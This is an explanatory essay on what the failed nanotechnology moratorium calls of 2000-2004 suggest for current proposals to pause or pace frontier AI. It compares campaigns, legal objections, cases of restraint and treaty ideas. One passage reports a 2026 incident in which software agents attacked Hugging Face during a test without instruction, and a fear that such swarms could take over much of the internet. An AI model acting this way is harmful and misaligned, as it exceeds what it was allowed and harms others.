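# What the failed nanotechnology moratorium calls suggest for proposals to pause AI

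## What was asked of nanotechnology and what is asked of AI

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices with parts a few billionths of a metre across. Between 2000 and 2004, a well-known American computer scientist and a Canadian campaign group asked for parts of the field to stop. No government imposed a general halt, and public spending on the field grew. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Further calls have followed, most recently from the head of a leading AI company. The debate over pausing AI is still going on, and the nanotechnology episode, which is over, may hold some lessons for both supporters and opponents of a pause.

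The requests differed in kind. A moratorium suspends an activity, by law or voluntary agreement, until certain conditions are met. Relinquishment gives up a line of research permanently. In the AI debate, a pause temporarily stops the training of systems above a stated level. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but allows training to continue. Campaigners and journalists have used these terms more loosely, and several of the documents below mix them.

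### Materials on sale and machines on paper

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme in the field, defines nanotechnology as "the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale". The definition, which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reproduces, puts that scale at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It also requires the material to behave at that size in some distinctive way that makes new uses possible.

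Much of the distinctive behaviour of nanoparticles comes from their surface area. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/*d*, so a gram of powder with particles 10 nanometres across has 100 times the surface of a gram with particles 1,000 nanometres across. Reactions on a solid happen at its surface. ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002), the first of the campaign papers to ask for a moratorium, says that a catalyst with 10-nanometre particles is about 100 times as reactive as the same catalyst with 1,000-nanometre particles. Particle size also affects how a material interacts with light. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in old-fashioned sunscreen, turns transparent when the grains are small enough but still blocks ultraviolet rays.

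By 2002 companies were selling engineered nanomaterials of this sort in bulk. Nanophase, a firm near Chicago, had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles the year before, according to ETC Group, and its customers included sunscreen makers. The French company Babolat was putting carbon nanotubes into tennis racquets. Nanotubes, which scientists first identified in 1991, are hollow cylinders of pure carbon that are far stronger than steel for their size. Most of the other products were finer-grained versions of compounds that industry had used for decades.

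The word nanotechnology also had an older and much more ambitious meaning. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines too small to see, which he named assemblers, would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler that can build anything from the right raw materials can presumably build another assembler, and the two can then build two more. Forty such doublings turn one machine into about a trillion. Drexler thought this copying could make almost any product cheap, but it also created the danger that people in the field nicknamed grey goo, in which the machines escape control and consume the living environment for raw material. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

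Nobody had built an assembler in 2000, and ETC Group wrote in 2002 that "no self-replicating machines of any size exist today". So a person who asked for nanotechnology to stop could have meant either powders already in shops or machines that some physicists thought would never work.

### The calls about nanotechnology, 2000 to 2004

Bill Joy, the chief scientist at the large computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped create the programming language Java. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, dealt with genetic engineering and robotics as much as with nanotechnology. Joy worried that all three could lead to self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an organism or machine that copies itself can turn a single accident or malicious act into a catastrophe. He also thought these technologies were harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because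 companies were developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb in secret laboratories, and because anybody can copy ideas, which need no mining or refining.

Joy admired Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics using single molecules as circuit elements had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's chapters on danger, and by the time he wrote the essay he thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

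Joy reached his proposal by elimination. Some people had suggested that humanity spread into space to survive its own inventions. Joy answered that this would leave most people behind and that the dangers might well follow the colonists. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the planet. Joy thought the shield would be extremely dangerous, because it could malfunction and attack the living world it was meant to protect. He saw the same difficulty with shields against engineered organisms and robots. That left what he called relinquishment, in which people would choose not to develop the most dangerous technologies and would stop seeking some of the knowledge behind them.

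The Wired essayist offered biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had abandoned their development unilaterally and without preconditions, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 had then outlawed biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledged that a ban on commercial technologies would be harder to police. Verification, he wrote, gets harder the more the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and these technologies have no clear division between civilian and military uses. Inspectors would have to work online as well as in laboratories, on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they admitted inspectors. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and be ready to blow the whistle on colleagues.

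Joy's immediate request, however, was only for a much larger discussion. He had already raised the subject at Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. The essay does not include a draft treaty, list experiments to give up, or name a government that should act first.

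The first demand addressed to governments came two years later from the ETC Group (Erosion, Technology and Concentration) and concerned the powders. The group, a campaign organisation in Winnipeg, had become known under its earlier name, RAFI, for its part in the fight over genetically modified crops. Its paper *No Small Matter!* is dated May/June 2002 but cites a conversation of 18 July. Zehle (2002, *No Small Matter*) forwarded the announcement to an internet mailing list on 25 July, so the paper probably appeared in late July.

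A March meeting at the US Environmental Protection Agency prompted the moratorium call. Researchers from Rice University in Texas told officials that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. ETC Group set aside the grey goo debate and complained that a few far-sighted people were studying the risks of machines that might exist one day, while almost nobody was tracking the effects of products already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, had looked at nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreens and decided that it was a grade of an ingredient already approved and needed no separate treatment.

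The paper called on the heads of state about to meet at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg (26 August to 4 September 2002) to declare "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials". Read literally, this would have exempted laboratory research and materials already in production. The paper did not say how long the moratorium should last. Alongside it, the paper proposed a worldwide evaluation of the technology's effects on health, the environment and society, and a legally binding treaty covering new technologies in general, the International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. The summit declared no moratorium.

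In January 2003 ETC Group launched a much longer document, the 80-page *The Big Down*, at the World Social Forum, a gathering of activists in Porto Alegre, Brazil. *The Big Down* uses the group's own term, "Atomtech", instead of nanotechnology and divides the field into four steps: bulk production of nanoparticles, fabrication of small structures and devices, molecular manufacturing, and the merging of living with non-living matter. The group considers each step riskier than the one before, and its demands differ by step.

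On nanoparticles, *The Big Down* repeats the previous summer's request in nearly the same words. It goes further on molecular manufacturing, saying the work "must not proceed", even in the laboratory, until society has understood and assessed it. This second demand is closest to Joy's, but it leaves open a restart, which relinquishment would rule out. The report bases both demands on the precautionary principle, which it explains as governments' duty to prevent harm before science has established the harm for certain, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the technology. It also repeats the request for an evaluation treaty and asks for a new United Nations centre to monitor corporate power. Much of the text is about corporate power, including who will own the technology and whether the poor will lose by it, as they did at first in earlier industrial revolutions.

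The replies came within days. In Semiconductor Digest (2003), Mike Roco, who headed the US programme, responded that the concerns were important but his organisation was already dealing with them, that there was no proof of a coming catastrophe, and that the benefits were large. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, thought banning molecular manufacturing would be about as useful as banning faster-than-light travel, since nobody was doing it. Pat Mooney, the ETC Group's director, told the same publication that his first priority was the treaty, not the moratoria. He said a halt could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and governments agreed on oversight.

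A third paper, ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003), followed on 14 April 2003 with the moratorium in its title. It counted more than 140 companies making nanoparticles and listed goods that contained nanoscale ingredients, including burn dressings, stain-resistant trousers and car fuel lines. It called for a *mandatory* moratorium. The immediate halt would now apply to the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories, which the 2002 text had not mentioned, and governments were to "urgently consider" extending it to products that touch the skin or enter the lungs or the gut. In the accompanying release, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003), Mooney called this "the only reasonable policy response".

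The 2003 paper is also the first to explain how the halt would end. Researchers would meet at once to agree on best practices for laboratory workers. Governments would adopt these, with monitoring and reporting so that the rules could change as evidence came in. Meanwhile, the United Nations would start work on binding rules for the wider effects. Under this plan, the moratorium "need not be long-lasting". By ETC Group's own account, industry had condemned the earlier call almost unanimously. One objection was that nobody could show nanoparticles to be safe if laboratories could not test them. Another was that a halt would push research underground, where it would be more dangerous.

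No government ever imposed a general halt on nanotechnology research or on nanomaterials. In July 2004 the group was still protesting the lack of oversight, but *Nanotech* (2004), the notice of its next report, claimed that governments on both sides of the Atlantic were beginning to concede that existing safety rules might not be adequate for nanoscale materials.

Public funding for nanotechnology, meanwhile, was rising. *The Big Down* put government funding in the United States, Japan and Europe at about $2 billion a year and rising sharply, and found that more than 30 national governments had started research programmes. The European Union had set aside $1.3 billion for 2002 to 2006, twice its previous commitment. South Korea's planned funding for 2002 was 93% above the year before. In the United States, the programme's annual budget was $710 million when the ETC Group made its demand in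 April 2003. The president's budget for 2004 gave it $849 million, about a fifth more, and the House of Representatives passed a bill worth $2.36 billion over three years, as Scientific American's *Nanotech* reported. Some of these increases predate the first call for a moratorium, so they were not a response to it, but they show that governments were already increasing funding when the ETC Group asked them to stop.

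### Frontier AI and training compute

The AI calls concern a different sort of activity, the development of neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes the parameters by hand. In training, a computer feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It does this over trillions of words. Later stages of training reward the network for useful answers or for finishing tasks such as writing a working program.

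All this takes arithmetic, and the total is the training compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of words or word fragments in the training data).

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so compute is a rough indicator of capability that a developer can estimate before training starts.

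Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring but had fallen well behind it by 2026.

### The calls about AI, 2023 to 2026

The first of the AI calls, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter dated 22 March from a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and "for at least 6 months". The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

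The letter argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that decisions this important should not be left to unelected technology executives. It cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute for the most advanced ones. The letter agreed with OpenAI and said that this point had come.

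During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system that complied would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers were to speed up work on new regulators, on liability for harm, and on tracking highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. The Future of Life Institute said explicitly that AI development in general could go on, and recommended that researchers spend the time making existing systems more accurate and easier to interpret. It also claimed that society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before. A footnote listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics, but not nanotechnology.

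No laboratory paused in answer to the letter, and no government stepped in with a moratorium.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. The count has since passed 134,000. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and in 2025 it did not exist. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition has no fixed length, and no government has enacted it. Although the statement calls it a prohibition, it is a moratorium in the sense used here, because it would end if both conditions were met, though they might never be.

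In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter, and in September the chief executive of one of those companies followed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, chiefly because AI systems were now helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misdirected but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

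His plan has three steps, not necessarily in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

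Amodei distinguishes pacing from the pause demanded in 2023. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. In his view, that had changed by 2026, and even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if safety researchers used it well.

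Two months later, in November, Amodei (2026) restated the distinction more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay moves beyond voluntary steps and outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun work with embedded evaluators and, by his account, a White House accord with AI companies included a call for similar steps across the industry.

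The table sets out the main demands of both series and what came of them.

| Date | Who asked | What was to stop or slow | For how long | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Bill Joy, in Wired | Development of the most dangerous genetic, nanotechnological and robotic technologies | For good | No government took it up |
| July 2002 | ETC Group | Commercial production of new nanomaterials | No term given; a global evaluation to begin | No moratorium at the Johannesburg summit |
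| January 2003 | ETC Group | The same, plus all work on molecular manufacturing | For molecular manufacturing, until society has assessed it | Rejected by the head of the US programme; funding rose |
| April 2003 | ETC Group | Laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles; possibly consumer products | Until governments adopt best practices; "need not be long-lasting" | No general halt |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No laboratory paused; no government moratorium |
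| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | No government has enacted it |
| September 2026 | Amodei | The pace of capability gains, with training to continue | No fixed term; "even an extra year or two" would help | Anthropic adopted the first step itself |
| November 2026 | Amodei | The same, by law, with speed limits on recursive self-improvement | No fixed term | A proposal for legislation |

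## Four views of what the nanotechnology failure shows

No government agreed to halt nanotechnology, and there are four ways to interpret that. Perhaps nobody can hold back a useful technology that many countries want. Perhaps the field's developers found something better than a halt. A halt may need conditions that were missing in 2002, or the governments may have made a mistake, as the ETC Group maintained. Writers on AI have made versions of all four arguments, mostly without mentioning nanotechnology, so applying them to nanotechnology often takes some inference.

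### A halt to a useful technology cannot hold

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings in reply to the 2023 open letter, makes a detailed case against a government-imposed moratorium in the United States. It does not object to companies slowing down by choice. It argues that a compulsory halt would delay benefits in medicine, climate modelling and education, including some that nobody can foresee yet. The legal basis for a halt would also be doubtful. No federal or state body has clear authority to order one. Congress has wide powers over commerce, but a company could argue that the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, also protects training on lawfully obtained data. Brookings considers that argument good but untested, and expects any moratorium to be challenged in court immediately.

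Enforcement looks harder still. The government lacks the staff and tools to check compliance, so it would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own, and it could not easily list which ones should. Without a whistleblower, a forbidden training run would almost certainly go unnoticed. Brookings contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need uranium and centrifuges that are scarce, hard to handle and useful for little else, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many permitted uses. Regulators would also have to choose a size limit and a way to measure it, and decide whether to cover new techniques that give smaller models the same ability. As the six months ran out, some people would want an extension and others different rules, and companies could not plan in the meantime, while developers abroad would continue their work throughout.

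Most of this also applies to nanotechnology, although Brookings does not mention it. By 2003 dozens of governments were funding research, and many of the products were finer grades of familiar compounds. If one country had halted research, the others would have continued, and inspectors would have struggled to tell a new nanomaterial from an old one. Nanotechnology Now reported that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which supported the field, was among those who expected a halt to drive research underground.

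The historical evidence for this view comes mostly from older technologies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, cites England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad, which barely slowed them. The review finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay such technologies, though it notes that the record is sparse because very few inventions have raised output tenfold. Its conclusion is also about holding growth down for several decades. A pause of six months or a few years would require much less, and the review says that regulation may delay AI's economic effects.

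Amodei rejects a pause for the reasons given earlier, none of which refers to nanotechnology. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully builders train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He disagrees with people who treat that chance as fixed. In his view, a careful company that stays in the field can also encourage others to be careful. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

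Amodei and Brookings both oppose a halt, but Amodei wants the law to set speed limits, and the Brookings objections bear on those too. If forbidden training runs can't be detected, neither can runs that go too fast. Amodei would address this by putting outside evaluators inside the companies, which Brookings did not consider in 2023.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to support the preference for slowing over stopping. In the model, people learn about a technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Using more is risky because they cannot undo it, but waiting delays the benefits, and they are impatient. Limiting use now keeps open the option of stopping later if bad news arrives. The paper proves that a speed limit that adapts over time works well whatever the firm wants and however it learns, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would still want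 to follow later. The paper also calls the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. That judgment was published in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and continuing may have been a bad risk to take even if it turned out well.

### Consultation did more than a halt would have

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley are among the few who have compared AI and nanotechnology directly, in a 2023 commentary in Nature Nanotechnology and an article for general readers in The Conversation. They call nanotechnology the AI of its time, with similar worries about lost jobs and an imagined apocalypse in grey goo.

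By their account, people in the field had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and expected it to turn against nanotechnology too. They had reason to, since campaign groups disputed the assurances of safety, protesters turned out, and environmental extremists mounted a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. Maynard, who co-chaired the US government's working group on health and environmental effects, remembers the work as whack-a-mole, with every solution seeming to produce a new problem.

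Maynard and Dudley think that involving a wide range of people, many of whom knew little about nanotechnology, saved the field. The National Nanotechnology Initiative convened activists and teachers as well as researchers and companies. Congress wrote this commitment to broad participation into the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, and federal money later paid for bodies such as the Center for Nanotechnology and Society at Arizona State University. Maynard and Dudley also credit partnerships between interested groups, agreed technical standards, and work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They call these efforts pivotal and point out that some AI hardware now depends on nanotechnology. In 2023, by contrast, the White House was consulting mainly the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings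 favoured technical experts. Maynard and Dudley consider this a mistake, because people who cannot follow the details of a technology can often see clearly how it will affect them.

The article names the ETC Group as a critic and mentions Joy's essay, but leaves out the demand for a moratorium. So Maynard and Dudley do not claim that consultation works better than a halt. That claim does follow if they are right that nanotechnology faced fears like those about AI, nobody stopped it, and it turned out well.

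Maynard's account is open to doubt because he is assessing work he helped to lead, and he was less satisfied with it at the time. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a news release about a paper he co-wrote, quotes the lead author, Hansen, as saying five years after the Act that "stakeholders and the public are not being fully engaged". Maynard said there was still a chance to get nanotechnology right, "but we are not there yet". Things may have improved later, but in ETC Group's *The Big Downturn presented in WSF* (2011), Mooney said the technology had arrived with "virtually no government oversight or public debate". ETC Group was hardly neutral either, as it had campaigned against the industry for nearly a decade.

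The consultation may not explain the outcome, even if it was as broad as Maynard and Dudley remember. Governments had put more than $50 billion into the field by the end of 2009, and a technology with that much support might have done well without any public meetings.

An unnamed Greenpeace campaigner quoted in a World Economic Forum article (2017) gives their view some support. Looking back on his work on nanotechnology, he wished his side had worried less about the "ology" and more about which parts of it were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. His regret counts against halting the whole field and in favour of the slower work of separating one risk from another.

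### Restraint is possible under the right conditions

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, begins with Joy's question of whether the world could give up a dangerous technology if it had to. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he argues that it has done so surprisingly often. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. States have started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. In an online comment Maas said he had listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation.

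He thinks people overlook such cases because they remember weapons that exist better than ones nobody built. When they do notice a case, they tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to develop it.

Sometimes, though, that assumption is correct. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to taste, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and liked the idea of touring. But electric cars of that period had a short range, and poor batteries held them back for most of a century. His list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which he says were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and mechanised sawmills, which English inventors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Neither case is much like a government agreeing to a moratorium. Maas concedes that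 cost, doubts about feasibility and political infighting explain many of the decisions. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public pressure in only a few, and those are the cases relevant to an AI pause.

The list also includes only technologies that people did hold back and leaves out those they tried and failed to hold back. It can show that restraint happens, but not how often attempts succeed.

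AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for stricter cases, in which actors had a strong incentive to use a technology but declined or hesitated (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up even the experiments it would first require. Geoengineering is better evidence than the electric car because the incentive was clear and people resisted it anyway.

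The same page lists nanotechnology, without explanation, among plausible cases of restraint that the group has not investigated. The group probably means Drexler's assemblers, since governments were paying companies and universities to develop nanoparticles. If so, the attempt to halt nanotechnology may have succeeded for assemblers even though it failed for nanoparticles. But many physicists thought assemblers were impossible, so work on them would have languished anyway.

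AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* proposes a reason why some halts hold. Few countries innovate much, because innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and countries that flout international rules tend not to attract innovation. Copying an existing invention is far easier. Regulators should therefore find it easier to prevent an invention than to stop one from spreading. This would explain why England failed to keep its machines at home, since they were already running. It also suggests that a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, is more likely to succeed than a ban on the models companies already sell.

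Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped when one party held back by itself: a long development path with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Nanoparticles had neither of the first two in 2002, since many companies were already selling them. Molecular manufacturing had the long, unprofitable path. Maas does not discuss either technology, but his conditions fit both outcomes. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features, and also lacks many of those that made weapons bans possible. He wants lawyers to study restraint so that it is available as a backup, but he does not recommend a halt.

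### The refusal was the mistake

ETC Group's *The Big Downturn?* (2010) reviews eight years of nanotechnology policy and repeats the group's call for a moratorium. By then, it says, hundreds of studies had found harmful effects from exposure to nanoparticles, and one survey had identified at least 1,600 products on the market. More than 60 governments had national programmes, but they still had no agreed definition of nanotechnology, no accepted standard for measuring it and no adequate safety rules. The group thought governments had spent too much to turn back. On this reasoning, the time to stop was at the start, before governments had spent much and while the groundwork was still to be done, and each year that governments refused made them more likely to refuse again.

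The report harshly criticizes the alternative that Maynard and Dudley praise, calling the OECD "Industry's PR Department" in one heading. An international dialogue on responsible development had stalled in 2008 over the meaning of "responsible", and companies had mostly declined to share information about their activities or toxicity data.

The 2010 report describes ETC Group's original demand a little too favorably. It says that in 2002 the group asked for the withdrawal of products that people eat or put on their skin, but the 2002 paper made no such request, and consumer products came up only the following year. The group also warned in 2003 that the technology's future could be "irreparably damaged" unless scientists backed a moratorium. That forecast has not proved accurate, since scientists did not back one and the field grew. The hundreds of studies show that particles can do harm,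 but showing that refusing a moratorium was a mistake would also require knowing how many injuries a halt would have prevented and what people would have gone without.

Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence argue similarly, although their usual precedent is nuclear weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, while even the people who build today's systems do not understand how they work inside. He argues that a solution has to bind everybody, because even if one company learned to control such a system, another could still build one it could not control. Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban today, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers and large data centres are visible from space. But he expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make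 a ban unenforceable, perhaps within a few years.

Under his plan, the United States would outlaw the development of superintelligence at home and negotiate an agreement with other countries, backed by inspections. Members would respond to any attempt by an outsider to develop it with sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to take the lead and cites the 2025 superintelligence statement in support.

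*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research as well as training, if the research makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. The treaty could extend to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if these began to look likely to produce superintelligence. The paper cites two precedents for controlling knowledge. American export law treats telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as exporting it, and until 1996 American rules classed cryptography as a munition. The cryptography rules are an awkward precedent, since the government gave them up.

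*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar regime, with limits on training compute and with large groups of AI chips kept in monitored data centres. People could keep using existing systems, which the paper does not treat as catastrophically dangerous. Its aim, more modest than Miotti's, is for governments to keep the ability to restrain AI in case they later decide they must. Even a government that opposes a halt today could therefore support some of the preparations.

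Supporters of this view, like the ETC Group, want to act before the technology is entrenched and before anyone can prove the harm. But superintelligence does not exist yet, which makes it more like molecular manufacturing than nanoparticles. Their case also depends heavily on Miotti's argument that no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces, which would make international rivalry a reason for the treaty. A government that accepts this has a strong reason to sign, but one that believes it could control superintelligence will want it and suspect that its rivals do too. Miotti notes that people were once just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain that restraint as well as any treaty does.

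### How much one failure can prove

Nuclear history also shows how hard it is to learn from one failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but it was never adopted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons writers on AI have drawn from it. Some take it as a warning that rivals will never think a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. Others find it encouraging that great powers seriously discussed the idea, since this suggests that radical proposals can briefly become possible.

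Nanotechnology is even harder to learn from. The campaign had no clear definition of what should stop and little support from people in the field. It could not point to proven harm to the public. Governments were competing, and no small group of suppliers controlled the materials. Suppose that insider support is the one thing a moratorium needs. Then this campaign was bound to fail. It was equally bound to fail if the one thing needed is proven harm, or if a moratorium needs all five, or if no moratorium on a useful technology can ever succeed. Bayes' rule puts this exactly. For any two explanations A and B,

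odds of A against B after the failure = odds before × P(failure given A) / P(failure given B).

If both explanations made failure nearly certain, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Someone who in 2000 considered "halts never hold" and "halts need insider support" equally likely should still have done so in 2010. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the nanotechnology case is only one of them. The failure counts against the idea that a determined campaign and an appeal to precaution are enough on their own. It does not show whether governments were right to refuse, which depends on the losses a halt would have caused and the harm it would have prevented.

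More cases would help if each differed from nanotechnology in only one respect, but such cases are rare. Molecular biologists themselves proposed a moratorium in the mid-1970s, according to Time's *The Dark Side of Science*. Their proposal covered a few kinds of laboratory experiment and no products on sale, so insider support was not the only way it differed from the nanotechnology proposals. RAND, another American research institute, compares the governance of AI with that of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not nanotechnology.

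It is more useful to consider how AI stands on each disputed condition separately. Brookings doubts that a regulator could define the forbidden work, while the treaty's supporters would define it by training compute. The ETC Group wanted scientists to back its moratorium, whereas Maynard and Dudley want non-scientists involved, so they differ on whose support counts. Miotti would act before the harm arrives, but *Technology Speed Limits* sees value in learning from more powerful systems. Amodei thinks competition with authoritarian states rules out a halt, while Miotti thinks those states would have their own reasons to join one. Brookings considers computing power too common to police, but Miotti thinks the supply of advanced chips is narrow enough to police. It is also an open question whether the ETC Group's demand, which every government refused, helped bring about the consultation and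 safety research that Maynard and Dudley credit with the field's success.

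## Whether the thing to be stopped can be defined

A company can obey a moratorium only if it can tell which of its projects the moratorium covers. Between July 2002 and April 2003, the ETC Group twice changed what it wanted to halt, so a firm trying to comply would have had to stop something different each time. People who want to pause or slow AI have had similar trouble defining what should stop. They have one advantage over the nanotechnology campaigners, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and no property of a nanoparticle was as easy to count.

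### What the ETC Group asked to halt

The first demand covered only the commercial production of new nanomaterials (The Kurzweil Library, *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*, 2002). Nanophase, the zinc oxide maker near Chicago, could have kept selling its existing powders, and university chemists could have kept inventing new ones. In January 2003 the group added all research on molecular manufacturing, which affected neither Nanophase nor the chemists. In April it called for a moratorium on the laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles. The chemists would have had to stop, but it was unclear whether Nanophase would.

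The April press release is inconsistent about what should stop. Its heading calls for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles in general. Its first paragraph refers to nanomaterials that laboratories are making and that companies have "in some cases commercialized", but its last demand is only that laboratories stop using them. The heading would cover a factory that makes sunscreen with nanoparticles, but the last demand would not.

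New evidence probably explains some of this change. By April, as ETC Group noted, two studies had indicated that carbon nanotubes could damage lung tissue in mice, a reason to worry about workers who handle them. But when a demand keeps changing, opponents can choose to answer its weakest part. When Reynolds joked about banning faster-than-light travel, he was talking about molecular manufacturing and did not address the powders.

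Even the narrow 2002 version depended on the word "new". Zinc oxide is an old compound, but a firm that switches from 40-nanometre to 30-nanometre grains of it may or may not be making a new material. The ETC Group had criticised American regulators for treating nanoscale titanium dioxide as the ingredient they already knew, so it presumably thought a change of size could make a material new, but it did not say how large the change had to be. It had also complained that no regulator was responsible for the technology, so nobody had the job of deciding what counted as new.

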